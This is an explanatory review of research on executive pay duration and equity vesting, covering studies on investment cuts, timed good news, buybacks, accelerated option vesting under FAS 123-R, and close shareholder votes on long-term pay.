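The duration of the executive's pay would be two years if all her shares vested together after four years. It would also rise, to 1.67 years, if the company cancelled her bonus, even though she could still sell her shares as early as before. Requiring her to hold the shares after they vest would not increase it.

The average also doesn't show when the shares vest. If all her shares vested together after two and a half years, her pay duration would again be 1.25 years, but she would have nothing to sell for the first two years and $2 million of shares to sell in the third. Pay duration measures how long-term a year's pay package is as a whole, but not which quarters she has most to gain from a high share price in.

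### How long pay runs in practice

*Establishing an Executive Pay Duration Measure*, a summary from Olin Business School, gives average pay durations for S&P 1500 companies from 2006 to 2009. The average was 1.44 years for chief executives and 1.22 years for all top executives. Among chief executives, the half with shorter durations averaged 0.6 years and the other half about 2.3 years.

These figures are lower than the three or four years that grants often take to vest in full, because some of the pay arrives sooner. A grant that vests in three equal yearly parts has an average wait of two years. Chief executives in the sample also received about a fifth of their pay in cash, which has no wait, and this brings the pay duration down to about 1.6 years.

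Performance awards can lengthen pay duration. FW Cook found that restricted shares vesting in equal parts over three years were common in 2024, as were performance awards that executives earn at the end of three years. A package that is one-fifth cash, with the rest split equally between these two kinds of award, has a pay duration of two years.

Gopalan compared the averages in the sample with the length of corporate projects, which he said is typically five to ten years. The gap is large, but it overstates the problem because investors who recognise a project's value can raise the share price long before the project pays out. New grants each year also keep a large part of an executive's wealth tied to later prices.

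Gopalan and colleagues found that executives' pay runs longer at companies that spend more on research relative to their size, have more opportunities to grow and own more long-term assets. It is also longer at less risky companies and at those whose shares have recently done well. Olin Business School lists defence, electrical equipment and coal among the industries with long pay durations. Finance and trading companies had the 11th-longest of 48 industries, which surprised Gopalan because he had expected their pay to be among the shortest after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had the shortest pay durations within that group.

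### Shorter pay and more flattering accounts

Accruals are the differences between the profit a company reports and the cash it receives, and many of them depend on estimates. Suppose customers owe a company $100 million. If the company expects never to collect 5% of that, it records a cost of $5 million now. If it assumes 3% instead, this year's profit is $2 million higher, and a later year's profit will be $2 million lower if the 5% estimate was right. Researchers estimate the normal level of accruals for a similar company and call the remainder abnormal or discretionary.

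Companies whose chief executives had shorter pay durations reported more of the abnormal accruals that raise current earnings, according to Gopalan and colleagues. Olin Business School adds that the relationship was stronger at small companies, young companies and those whose shares trade less easily. Investors may find it harder to detect estimates that raise earnings at such companies.

This matches what the theory predicts, but abnormal accruals are an imperfect sign of manipulation. The 169 chief financial officers surveyed for *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013) attributed about half of the quality of earnings to factors outside managers' control. Some accruals that a statistical model classes as abnormal may therefore reflect those factors rather than a manager's choices. Accruals also capture only one way to raise profit. If the executives surveyed in 2003 answered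 honestly, most companies would rather cut spending than change accounting assumptions, so a study of accruals could miss the more common form of short-termism.

The larger difficulty is that companies choose how long pay takes to vest. Longer vesting makes pay more expensive, and a company has more reason to accept that expense when its projects take years to mature. A drug company may therefore combine long vesting periods with heavy research spending even if the vesting periods have no effect on its chief executive's decisions.

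The link with accruals has similar alternative explanations. A company whose shares have done well tends to have longer-term pay and less need to make its accounts look better. Mispriced shares could also be a common cause. Gopalan and colleagues expect mispricing to go with shorter-term pay, and investors who misprice a company may also be easier to mislead with its accounts.

Companies whose chief executives' pay takes longer to vest also have debt that falls due sooner, according to *Duration of executive compensation and maturity structure of corporate debt* (2022). The study argues that long vesting encourages investments such as research, which lenders find hard to judge, and that companies respond by borrowing for shorter periods. Another possible explanation is that companies already doing a lot of research choose both long vesting and short loans.

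Researchers can adjust for measurable differences between companies, such as size or past returns, but not for everything a board knows about its company's prospects. Boards' habit of copying other companies' pay plans weakens the link between pay and prospects but doesn't remove it, because boards tend to copy companies like their own. To separate the effect of pay from the board's reasons for choosing it, researchers need changes in an executive's incentives that don't depend on the company's current prospects, such as when equity vests on a date the board set years earlier.

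## What chief executives do when their equity is about to vest

When a board grants shares in 2006 on a three-year schedule, it fixes how many will vest in 2009 without knowing whether the spring of 2009 will be a good time to invest. *Equity Vesting and Investment*, by Edmans and colleagues, relies on this fact. If a company invests less in quarters when more of its chief executive's equity vests, its current prospects are unlikely to be the reason. Economists call this a natural experiment, in which circumstances change people's incentives much as an experimenter would.

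### Measuring the equity that vests in a quarter

Since 2006, American companies have had to publish details of each equity grant to their top executives. The data company Equilar collects these details for the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American companies, but only by year. Edmans and colleagues bought the records for 2006 to 2010 and worked out in which quarter the equity vested.

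In June 2008, for example, James McCann, chief executive of the retailer 1-800-Flowers.com, held 20,000 unvested options with an exercise price of $8.45 and an expiry date of 2 December 2014. A year later only 10,000 were still unvested, so the other 10,000 had vested during that year. Options normally vest and expire on anniversaries of the grant, which puts the vesting date in December 2008. By the same reasoning, another 10,000 options with an exercise price of $6.52 vested that October.

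An option usually gains less than a dollar when the share price rises by a dollar, so the researchers multiplied each option by its delta, the change in its value for a one-dollar change in the share price. McCann's 20,000 options counted as 16,345 shares, worth about $98,400 at the previous quarter's closing price of $6.02. He would have gained nothing by exercising them at that price, but they could still become profitable if the price rose. Giving such options a weight of zero didn't change the study's results.

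Restricted shares have no expiry date, so Edmans and colleagues estimated their vesting dates from each company's grant dates. This is less precise, but grant dates are fairly regular. Of the companies that granted restricted shares more than once after 2006, 83% had repeated grants in the same month.

Vesting equity averaged $785,000 a quarter. No equity vested in 62% of quarters, so the average for the remaining quarters was about $2.1 million.

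### Comparing a company with itself

Edmans and colleagues estimated the relation between vesting and investment with a regression of this form:

$$\Delta I_{iq} = \beta V_{iq} + \gamma X_{i,q-1} + \mu_i + \tau_q + \varepsilon_{iq}$$

Here $\Delta I_{iq}$ is the change in company $i$'s investment from the previous quarter to quarter $q$, divided by its total assets, and $V_{iq}$ is its chief executive's vesting equity. $X$ stands for other influences, including the company's cash, debt and recent share returns, and the executive's age, salary and other equity. $\tau_q$ covers the year and the season, and $\varepsilon_{iq}$ is the unexplained remainder.

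The term $\mu_i$ is a firm fixed effect, a separate constant for each company. Suppose a drug company expands its research quickly every year and its chief executive never has much equity vesting, while a steel company barely expands and its chief executive has a lot. Comparing the two would make vesting look harmful even if it had no effect. The fixed effect removes each company's average growth, so the estimate depends on whether a company invests less than it usually does when more of its chief executive's equity than usual vests.

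Across 26,724 company-quarters, more vesting equity was associated with lower growth in all five measures of investment: research, two versions of capital spending, and research combined with each version. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, annualized growth in research and net capital spending was lower by 0.2% of assets. That is 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company.

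The evidence is weaker for the level of investment than for its growth. All five estimates for the level were still negative, but only one was statistically significant at 5%. Edmans and colleagues suggest that executives find it easier to hire fewer new researchers than to dismiss existing ones. Their main finding is therefore that spending grows more slowly when equity vests, not that companies dismantle research programmes.

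### Why not look at the sales themselves?

Comparing investment with the shares executives actually sold wouldn't reliably show whether the wish to sell at a high price causes the slowdown. An executive who learns that demand is collapsing may sell her shares and cut investment for that same reason. The comparison would also include sales that executives didn't foresee. If a divorce in May forces an executive to sell, she couldn't have cut the April budget with that sale in mind.

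Edmans and colleagues therefore used vesting equity as an instrument, meaning something that affects chief executives' equity sales but has no separate connection with investment. They predicted each quarter's sales from vesting equity and the other influences, then used the predicted sales instead of actual sales in the investment regression. Higher predicted sales went with lower investment growth on all five measures. Actual sales had almost no relation to investment growth, probably because so many of them were unplanned.

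This method works only if vesting affects investment solely through expected sales. But vesting also removes a reason to stay at the company, and other researchers have found that more chief executives leave after their equity vests. An executive who expects to leave may lose interest in long-term projects whether or not she plans to sell. The regressions account for the arrival of a new chief executive, but nobody can observe which executives are privately planning to leave.

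### Telling investors before selling

A spending cut in April raises the earnings the company announces in July, but it does little for an executive who sells shares in May unless investors hear the good news before then. Edmans and colleagues therefore looked for signs that executives shared it early.

Companies can publish earnings guidance, a statement about the results they expect. When a chief executive had one standard deviation more equity vesting in a quarter, the company issued 0.04 more pieces of positive guidance, or one more every 25 quarters. The amount of negative guidance didn't change. Analysts also raised their earnings forecasts during quarters with more vesting equity.

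Positive guidance raised the share price by an average of 2.5% relative to the market over three days. Executives made 67% of a quarter's sales within 20 trading days after positive guidance. They benefited from the higher price, though they may not have chosen the timing. Most guidance comes out with the previous quarter's results, and many companies let executives trade only in the weeks after results.

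An executive who promises too much risks missing the new forecast, but promising too little lowers the price she gets for her shares. The results fit a compromise. One standard deviation more vesting equity raised the chance of beating the forecast by a cent or less by 4 percentage points, from a base of 11.1%, but didn't raise the chance of beating it by more than a cent. The executives in the 2003 survey described the same concern with the last cent or two of earnings.

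### Did boards expect a bad quarter?

Edmans and colleagues tested whether boards schedule vesting for quarters with few good projects by counting only equity granted at least two years earlier, since forecasts should be worse over longer periods. The link with investment remained for all five measures, although one was significant only at the 10% level. The slowdown in investment was also larger at older and bigger companies. Boards trying to avoid vesting when good projects were available would have had most reason to do so at young companies, which tend to have more such projects.

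A company's own seasonal cycle is harder to rule out as an explanation than the board's foresight. Suppose a retailer refits its shops every autumn and grants equity every February. Its investment falls each winter, just as equity vests, and recovers later in the year. The regression removes seasonal patterns that companies share, and the fixed effect removes the retailer's average growth, but neither removes a cycle specific to this retailer. Such cycles would distort the result only if quiet seasons and vesting dates coincided at many companies. Most American companies end their financial year in December, so the shared seasonal term probably captures much of any such pattern.

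### Did the cuts remove waste?

If chief executives habitually invest too much, the cuts may have been efficient. Edmans and colleagues reasoned that an executive who was removing waste would improve other things too, but they found no change in sales growth, the cost of goods sold or operating expenses. This is weak evidence against the cuts being efficient, because an executive can cancel a bad project without running the rest of the company any better.

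Vesting had a larger effect at companies where institutions such as pension funds owned less of the stock. In the half of the sample with low institutional ownership, $\beta$ was −0.437 for research and net capital spending combined. In the other half it was −0.069, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Institutions with large stakes have reason to study a company's long-term value, so cutting research to raise earnings should raise its share price less. But they may also have stopped wasteful projects earlier, which would leave less waste to cut when equity vests.

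Edmans and colleagues found some evidence that investment growth recovered in each of the next three quarters. This suggests that executives had postponed good projects, since they would have no reason to restart worthless ones they had cancelled. The recovery wasn't statistically reliable for every measure, and the researchers accept that they can't rule out that the cuts were efficient. If short-termism is the right explanation, the recovery also suggests a milder form of it, in which some projects were delayed rather than abandoned. A six-month delay may do serious harm to a company racing a rival to market, though it may matter little at a steel mill.

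### Why the effect is small

On average, chief executives held $785,000 of equity vesting in the quarter and $5.66 million that would not vest until after the current year. If an executive with these holdings sells everything that vests and owns no other shares, the earlier inequality implies that she gains only from cuts that reduce later value by less than about 14 cents for each dollar they add to the current price. Even with $2.1 million vesting, the average for quarters when anything vests, the limit is about 37 cents. Her unvested equity removes her incentive to make the most destructive cuts, which a board would probably notice anyway.

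The executive's gain is also modest. Edmans and colleagues estimate it at about $24,000 by multiplying the 2.5% price rise after positive guidance by $958,414, the average amount sold in the following 20 trading days. They compare this with the median profit from illegal insider trading in the 1980s, about $35,000 per security in 2008 dollars. People risked prosecution for those profits, while cutting investment is legal.

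The comparison shows that a gain of this size can tempt some wealthy people, but it doesn't quite match the main result. One standard deviation more vesting equity is linked to $140,000 of extra sales, on which a 2.5% higher price would earn the executive only another $3,500. Few chief executives would slow a research programme for that amount. But this is an average, which can hide large differences. Executives sold nothing in 68% of quarters, so a minority who planned large sales could account for most of the slowdown.

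### Good news in vesting months

A press release is easier to delay than a factory, so Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018) examined what companies announce when equity vests in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*. They collected vesting dates from 1994 to 2011 and 337,547 news items from a database that begins in 2002. They separated discretionary news, such as product announcements and conferences, from news whose date the chief executive can't easily move, such as earnings announcements and annual meetings.

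When shares vested, 57% of executives sold in the same month, and only another 6% made their first sale in the month after. For options, the figures were 32% and 7%. The researchers used vesting months to predict when an executive would sell. In the predicted months, companies released 0.57 more discretionary news items, an increase equal to 20% of the average. The increase came from news with a positive tone, which the researchers judged by counting positive and negative words. Non-discretionary news stayed the same.

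The 20% applies only to months in which the executive sells. Many executives don't sell in a vesting month, so the change in an ordinary vesting month must be smaller. In a draft of the study, Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2015) found 7% more discretionary news in vesting months than in the months before them.

Companies also released less discretionary news in the months just before and after vesting, which suggests that executives moved announcements rather than producing more of them. If equity vested in May, a product launch that was ready in April could wait, and one planned for June could come early. The regressions controlled for months with earnings announcements, annual meetings and board meetings, and the pattern appeared both at companies that restrict when insiders can trade and at those that don't.

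One discretionary news item in a vesting month raised the share price by 0.40% relative to expectations over 16 days. After 31 days, the gain had shrunk to 0.25%. The median executive who sold did so five days after the release. A 0.40% rise adds $21,040 to the average $5.26 million of equity that vested in a year.

These gains are tiny compared with the value of a company, and Edmans and colleagues don't claim to have found a major conflict between executives and shareholders. The delay mostly affects people who had to act without the news, such as an investor who sold in April or a supplier deciding whether to offer credit, and an earlier announcement helps them. The study is stronger evidence that executives pay attention to vesting dates than that the dates do lasting damage.

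### Buybacks and acquisitions

*The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) studies share buybacks and acquisitions, whose consequences are more visible than those of cancelled projects.

A buyback often lifts the share price for a while, but whether it benefits the remaining shareholders depends on the price the company pays. If a company with 100 shares, each truly worth $50, buys back ten for $60 each, it spends $600 of its $5,000, and the remaining 90 shares are worth $48.89 each. If the market price later falls to that value, the fall shows that the company overpaid, even though the buyback didn't cause the fall. Later share returns can therefore measure the value of a buyback.

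Interpreting the evidence on acquisitions requires a stronger assumption, that the deal caused much of the later returns. Edmans and colleagues argue that an acquisition is often the most important decision a company makes. Their example is Bazaarvoice, a software company that bought its main competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. The share price rose above $20, and Bazaarvoice's officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued under competition law. Bazaarvoice eventually had to sell PowerReviews, and its shares fell below $7. The insiders sold before the deal went wrong, but their sales alone don't prove that vesting motivated it.

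The researchers collected data on monthly buybacks by hand from company filings and studied buybacks and acquisitions from 2006 to 2015. The table gives their estimates of the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the equity vesting in a month, with later returns measured against the whole stock market.

| | Buybacks | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Companies acting in an average month | 24.5% | 5.7% |
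| Change in that proportion | +1.2 percentage points | +0.2 percentage points |
| Change in return, first year afterwards | −0.44% | −0.25% |
| Change in return, second year afterwards | −0.44% | −0.24% |

The extra 0.2 percentage points means that a company has one more month with an acquisition in every 500. Only all-cash deals became more likely, and investors tend to welcome those most. For buybacks, the return was a further 0.19% lower in the third year, with no clear difference in the fourth. The evidence on acquisitions is weaker. The researchers compared returns in each of four years with three benchmarks, and all 12 estimates were negative, but only five were statistically significant.

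They also looked at goodwill, the part of an acquisition price above the fair value of the assets an accountant can identify. A company writes goodwill down when it decides the acquired business is worth less than it thought. Over four years, write-downs averaged 15.07% of deal value, and a one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity raised that average by 0.38 percentage points. The increase is small, but it is consistent with the returns and comes from the accounts rather than the stock market.

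Chief executives tended to sell their own shares just after announcing a buyback. In months when they had equity vesting, they sold an average of 0.008% of the company in the two days after the announcement, compared with 0.003% in the two days before. If an executive believed the shares were cheap enough for the company to buy, selling her own would be odd. She might still sell to diversify, but that wouldn't explain why she waited for the announcement.

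Edmans and colleagues checked whether companies bought back more shares only because slower investment left them with more cash. The link between vesting and buybacks remained when they excluded quarters in which investment fell.

### Small losses and noisy returns

Even if vesting caused all the lower returns after buybacks, the buybacks would have cost shareholders little. In months when companies bought back shares, they bought an average of 0.41% of their own stock. At a company worth $5.5 billion, the sample average, that is about $22.5 million. If the shares then return about 1.1% less over three years, the company has overpaid by roughly $240,000, which the shareholders who sold have gained. A buyback of this size couldn't plausibly cause the value of the whole company to fall by 1.1%, or about $60 million.

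Long-run returns are also noisy. A single company's shares can beat or trail the market by 30% in a year, so an estimate of 0.44% depends on averaging many cases and choosing the right benchmark. The dollar value of vesting equity rises with the share price. If 10,000 shares vest every March, vesting equity is highest in the year when the price is highest. A company's shares tend to do worse than their own average after a peak. A regression with firm fixed effects compares returns with that average, so it can link high vesting equity to low later returns even if the executive did nothing to cause them.

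Edmans and colleagues partly address this by also comparing companies with one another in the same month, which doesn't depend on a company's own later average. They picked out the fifth with the most vesting equity and measured returns against companies of similar size, valuation and recent performance. With this and two other ways of choosing the top fifth, companies that bought back shares trailed the benchmark by 1% to 1.6% in the second year.

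The negative returns are also hard to explain in theory. In Stein's model, investors know that managers inflate earnings and allow for it in the price, so they aren't disappointed later. For returns to be lower after vesting, investors must overlook information that companies have largely published. The researchers reply that vesting schedules are hard to piece together, and that most people who follow executive pay look at its size. That is plausible for the years they studied, but if they are right, investors could trade on the schedules and the negative returns should become smaller.

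### The earnings calendar

The most serious challenge to the buyback results comes from Dittmann, Li and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Equity-based compensation and the timing of share repurchases* that vesting and buybacks coincide because the company's reporting calendar sets the timing of both.

A company's share buybacks can coincide with the vesting of its chief executive's equity even if she has no influence over the buybacks, because both can follow the earnings calendar. For example, a company whose financial quarter begins on 1 April might announce the previous quarter's results on 6 May. To avoid accusations of insider trading, it stops buying its own shares about 20 days before a quarter ends and resumes about three days after the results, so it can buy from 10 May until early June. Its board prefers to grant equity just after results, when investors have the latest information,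 so it makes a grant on 12 May. The shares vest on later anniversaries of that date, when the company is again buying back shares.

Dittmann and colleagues studied 2,377 American companies from 2006 to 2019. They found that the volume of buybacks rose by 42% from the first month of a financial quarter to the second, when most companies announce results. Equity grants, vesting and executives' share sales also peaked in the second month.

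They first reproduced the earlier finding that an extra $1 million of vesting equity went with 2.5% more buybacks than average. The link disappeared when they added controls for the month of the company's financial year and for the share of each month in which trading restrictions probably applied. Edmans, Fang and Huang had controlled for calendar months, but this removes only what companies have in common in a given month, such as May 2012. It doesn't account for companies with different financial years announcing their results in different months.

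The controls don't seem to have hidden a real effect by leaving too little variation to study. The calendar, the date and permanent differences between companies together explained only 14% of the variation in monthly vesting equity. An executive might also delay the earnings announcement to suit her sale, in which case controlling for the announcement would remove part of her influence. Dittmann and colleagues got the same answer when they used trading restrictions from the same quarter three years earlier.

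The two teams disagree about whether the amount of vesting equity matters. When Edmans, Fang and Huang looked only at months with some vesting, more vesting equity was still associated with more buybacks. This comparison addresses the objection that vesting months are simply busy months, but it doesn't fully control for the calendar, because some vesting months fall in the open trading period and others don't. Dittmann and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of shares vesting and buybacks once they controlled for the calendar.

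The calendar pattern was more pronounced where governance was strong, although an executive who timed buybacks for her own benefit should have found this easier where governance was weak. Dittmann and colleagues also found that companies were less likely to buy back shares in months when the chief executive sold. Earlier research had shown insiders selling while their companies were buying, but the legal definition of an insider includes anyone who owns more than 10% of the shares, and these large owners did the selling, not executives.

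Sales after buyback announcements have a similar explanation. If a company announces a buyback with its results, trading restrictions will have kept the executive from selling in the preceding weeks. Dittmann and colleagues found that when no restriction came before the announcement, executives sold equal amounts before and after it.

They found no long-term harm either. Buybacks that coincided with vesting or sales took place below the prevailing market price, and positive abnormal returns followed. Programmes in which the chief executive sold during the first year did better over four years than the average programme. This last comparison needs some caution because executives choose when to sell and may sell after the price has risen, whereas vesting dates are fixed years in advance.

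David Moore's 2023 study, which Dittmann and colleagues discuss, falls between the two positions. Moore used vesting schedules to predict sales and found that companies bought back more shares when they expected their chief executives to sell, but he found no effect on long-term shareholder value. The corporate calendar could explain the increase in buybacks, and the finding on shareholder value contradicts the claim of lasting harm. On current evidence, vesting probably has little effect on when companies buy back shares.

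The calendar argument is weaker against the other findings. The investment study used quarterly data, so it doesn't matter whether vesting falls in the first or second month of a quarter. The news study accounted for earnings announcements and found no change in news whose timing executives can't control. The acquisition results are more vulnerable, because boards approve large deals and many board meetings take place shortly before earnings announcements. Dittmann and colleagues tested only buybacks, so whether the calendar explains the acquisition results remains an open question.

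The dispute has affected regulation. *Share Repurchases* (2023), a note on the legal website TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports that the US Chamber of Commerce cited an earlier version of the calendar study to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was planning stricter disclosure rules for buybacks. A federal appeals court sent the rule back to the Commission in 2023.

Edmans and colleagues proposed banning executives from selling shares for a short period after a buyback. If the calendar explains the sales, the ban would mostly delay diversification. They also proposed that companies spread vesting across the four quarters instead of concentrating it on one anniversary, an idea that depends less on the outcome of this dispute. An executive with $2 million vesting each year would have $500,000 vest each quarter, so any one brief rise in the share price would be worth a quarter as much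 to her.

Spreading out vesting would also make the question easier to study, because fewer vesting dates would fall just after earnings announcements. Until then, researchers need dates that moved for some other reason, as happened when new accounting rules led companies to let options vest early.

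## What happens when vesting or deferral periods are changed from outside

In December 2004, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, issued a new standard, FAS 123-R. It required companies to deduct the value of employees' stock options from reported profits, a cost they could previously leave out. This gave companies a reason, largely unrelated to their investment plans, to bring vesting dates forward.

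The standard also covered options granted years earlier that had not yet vested. Suppose a company granted options worth $12 million at the start of 2004, all vesting after four years. If the standard took effect in January 2006, the company would have to report a cost of $3 million in each of the two remaining years. If it let the options vest in December 2005 instead, that $6 million would never reduce its reported profits.

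In *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, Ladika and Sautner (2020) studied 723 companies that removed the vesting periods on their chief executives' options in this way. The chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78%, the largest drop at these companies in ten years.

A rough calculation shows how much larger this change was than an ordinary vesting date. The average chief executive in the study of vesting quarters had $785,000 of equity vesting and $5.66 million still to vest, so she gained only from cuts that cost less than about 14 cents later for each dollar they added now. If her company lets 78% of the unvested equity vest at once, she can sell about $5.2 million and must keep about $1.2 million. If she sells everything she can, that limit rises to about $4.20.

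### Why the financial year mattered

Accelerating vesting was a "voluntary decision", according to *Accelerated Vesting of Stock Options in Anticipation of FAS 123-R*, which compares 355 companies that accelerated with 665 that didn't. Companies were more likely to accelerate when doing so avoided a larger cost, and when their options were underwater, meaning the exercise price was above the share price. A company that cares a lot about reported profits might both accelerate its options and cut research, even if vesting had no effect on its chief executive.

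Ladika and Sautner dealt with this problem by using the date on which the standard took effect. Under the SEC's *Amendment to Rule 4–01(a) of Regulation S–X Regarding the Compliance Date* (2005), a company other than a small business had to comply from its first financial year beginning on or after 15 June 2005. The deadline for accelerating options therefore depended on when the company's financial year ended:

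| Financial year ends | First financial year under the standard begins |
|---|---|
| 30 June | 1 July 2005 |
| 30 September | 1 October 2005 |
| 31 December | 1 January 2006 |
| 31 January | 1 February 2006 |
| 31 May | 1 June 2006 |

A company whose year ended on 31 May began a new one on 1 June 2005, two weeks before the cut-off, so it had almost another year to accelerate vesting. Companies with year-ends from June to December were much more likely to accelerate vesting in 2005, and those with year-ends from January to May in 2006. If early vesting reduces investment, investment should fall first in the June-to-December group and then in the January-to-May group. General anxiety about profits wouldn't produce that pattern, because it shouldn't depend on whether a company's year ends in May or June.

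Ladika and Sautner describe the two groups of companies as otherwise highly similar, but some differences are possible. For example, many retailers end their fiscal year in January, so a bad year for retailing could affect one group more than the other.

A more serious problem is that, from the date the standard took effect, each new option grant also reduced reported profits, and a company might have cut spending to make up for that. Chief executives whose incentives shortened more made larger cuts, which suggests that vesting was the cause. But a chief executive with many unvested options probably worked for a company with many unvested options overall, which also had the most to lose from the accounting change.

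### Lower investment, higher earnings

Companies that accelerated vesting cut both capital spending and research. At the median company, total investment fell by $14 million, according to Ladika and Sautner. That is almost eight times the $1.8 million a year that Edmans and colleagues linked to a one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity. The two estimates come from different companies and different measures of investment, but the theory predicts a larger effect when most of an executive's equity vests at once.

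Soon after the cuts, the companies reported higher earnings, beat analysts' forecasts more often and saw their share prices rise briefly. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares. Some of that increase was probably unrelated to the cuts, because the executives could now exercise options they would otherwise have had to hold. Still, the sales show that many of them used this new freedom while the share price was higher.

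These results are good evidence that removing vesting periods reduces investment. They are weaker evidence that the lost investment was worth making, because earnings and share prices would also have risen if the cuts had removed waste.

In an article for investors, Ladika and Sautner went further, writing that longer vesting periods "lead to more long-term investments and higher value creation". But their evidence comes from the opposite change, in which companies suddenly removed a wait that executives had already accepted as part of their pay. A company that lengthens the wait has to get executives to agree, usually by paying them more. It also starts from a vesting period of several years, which may already make the most destructive investment cuts unattractive to them.

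### One in five chief executives left

The same event shows how vesting helps companies keep executives. A chief executive who resigns normally loses her unvested options. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, found that acceleration let chief executives keep 33% more options if they left, and that the rate of voluntary departures then rose from 5% to 21%.

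Two details suggest that the options were the reason. Departures rose more among chief executives who would otherwise have waited longer for their options to vest, and among those whose options were further in the money. An executive with worthless options gained nothing when they vested early. Most of those who left weren't retiring. Ladika and Sautner say the typical one was in their mid-fifties, and many went on to sit on company boards or work in private equity.

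The departures also make the results on investment harder to interpret, since some chief executives may have cut research with a new job in mind rather than a share sale. The harm to shareholders is the same, but the remedy may differ, because a holding period that continues after an executive leaves would stop her from selling early without giving her a reason to stay.

Early drafts of this research gave quite different numbers from the published figures, which supersede them. *Do top executives behave myopically?* (Sautner, 2016) reported that option exercises had tripled and that voluntary departures had risen from 6.9% to 11%. Revisions of that size are a reason to trust the direction of the effects more than their exact size.

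### Proposals that passed or failed by a few votes

Evidence on longer-term incentives comes from votes at American companies on shareholder proposals that ask the board to tie more of executives' pay to long-term performance. Companies where such proposals pass easily differ from those where they fail badly. The former may have angrier shareholders or weaker boards, and either could affect later results.

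*Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) compares companies where proposals for more long-term equity pay narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed, a method called regression discontinuity. In February 2005, for example, such a proposal at the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies received 50.1% of votes. If chance largely decides such close votes, the two groups of companies should be similar apart from the result.

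The researchers collected 808 proposals that came to a vote between 1997 and 2012. Most had no chance, and about 55% of them received less than 30% of the vote. Only 65 finished within five percentage points of the threshold. To use the other votes as well, Flammer and Bansal estimated

$$y = \beta\,\text{Pass} + f_L(v) + f_R(v) + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is an outcome such as the company's share return on the day of the meeting, $v$ is the share of votes in favour, and Pass is 1 if the proposal passed and 0 if it failed. The curves $f_L$ and $f_R$ describe how the outcome changes with the vote below and above the threshold. $\beta$ is the jump between the two curves at the threshold, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder.

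The table gives the difference in return between companies where proposals passed and companies where they failed, after adjusting for movements in the wider market:

| Proposals compared | Number | Difference in return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 points from the threshold | 656 | 0.33% | 0.29 |
| Within 10 points | 152 | 0.68% | 0.41 |
| Within 5 points | 65 | 1.42% | 0.66 |
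| Within 2.5 points | 19 | 2.28% | 1.34 |
| All, using the two curves | 808 | 1.14% | 0.39 |

The difference is small for lopsided votes because investors can predict the result, so the share price already reflects it. The result of a close vote is news to them. If investors thought a proposal had an even chance, its passing should raise the price by half of what they think it is worth, and its failure should lower the price by the same amount. The difference between these two price changes is the full value that investors put on passing.

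Several checks support the claim that chance decided the close votes. Before the meeting, companies just above the threshold didn't differ significantly from those just below it in size, profits, pay or 14 other characteristics. Proposals also didn't cluster unusually just above or just below the threshold, as they might have if someone had been influencing the count. When Flammer and Bansal tested false thresholds of 45% and 55%, they found no jump.

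The estimates are still imprecise. For the 65 closest proposals, the data are compatible with a true difference from about 0.1% to 2.7%. The estimate from all 808 proposals looks more precise, but it depends on the shape of curves fitted largely to votes that were far from close.

### More research and later profits

The votes were not binding, so boards didn't have to act on proposals that passed. Flammer and Bansal couldn't see which boards carried out the proposals, so they looked at changes in pay. Long-term pay as a share of the chief executive's total pay rose by 3.8 percentage points in the year of the vote, and by 10.1 points over the second to fourth years after it.

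Research spending, which averaged 3.9% of assets, rose by 0.36% of assets in the year of the vote and by 0.49% in the next. Profits and sales growth dipped slightly in the year of the vote, but not by enough to rule out chance. In the second to fourth years after the vote, operating profit was higher by 0.9% of assets and sales growth by 3.9 percentage points, though the increase in sales growth narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. This pattern is consistent with a company starting to fund projects that take years to produce returns.

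The companies also filed more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. A larger share of the patents built mainly on technology that was new to the company. The patent results rest on few observations because the data ended in 2006. Ratings of how well the companies treated their employees and the environment also improved.

Unlike the results on investment after acceleration, these results include later profits, so they address whether the extra spending was worthwhile. But Flammer and Bansal note that they can't tell whether the research caused the higher profits. Both rose after the vote, and they could have done so for separate reasons.

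Longer incentives didn't seem to drive chief executives away. The estimated increase in departures was about two percentage points, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But the study could also have missed an increase of several points, so it offers only slight reassurance to directors who fear that longer incentives would make it hard to keep a chief executive.

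### What a close vote changed

The change in pay may not fully explain the rise in share prices. The median company in the sample had a market value of $14.2 billion, so a gain of 1.14% is worth about $160 million. The median chief executive earned $9.4 million, so moving 10.1% of that into long-term pay shifts less than $1 million a year. That change could still be worth $160 million if it greatly improved large decisions. Investors may also have raised the price because the vote showed that shareholders could organise against the board, whatever the proposal.

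Flammer and Bansal tried to isolate the effect of long-term pay. They used the vote to predict how much the long-term share of pay would rise, and found that a larger predicted rise went with a higher stock return. But because the vote is a single event, this method can't separate the effect of long-term pay from the effects of anything else the vote changed, including the board's fear of its shareholders.

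The proposals also did not necessarily lengthen any vesting period. They asked for more restricted shares, restricted options and long-term incentive plans, so a board could comply by replacing part of a cash bonus with shares that vest on its usual schedule. Suppose the executive with a salary of $1 million, a bonus of $1 million and $2 million of shares vesting over four years receives her bonus in shares instead. Her pay duration rises from 1.25 to almost 1.9 years, yet no share vests later than before. The study is therefore evidence for making more of an executive's pay long-term, but much weaker evidence on whether shares that now vest after three years should vest after five.

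The companies were also unusually large, with more than seven times the assets of other listed companies on average, because activist shareholders mostly target large companies. Flammer and Bansal found them similar to other companies with activist shareholders, but warn against applying the results to companies that have none. Smaller companies may gain more, because investors find their accounts harder to judge, or less, because a founder with a large stake already cares about the distant future.

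### Bankers' bonuses and the slow discovery of losses

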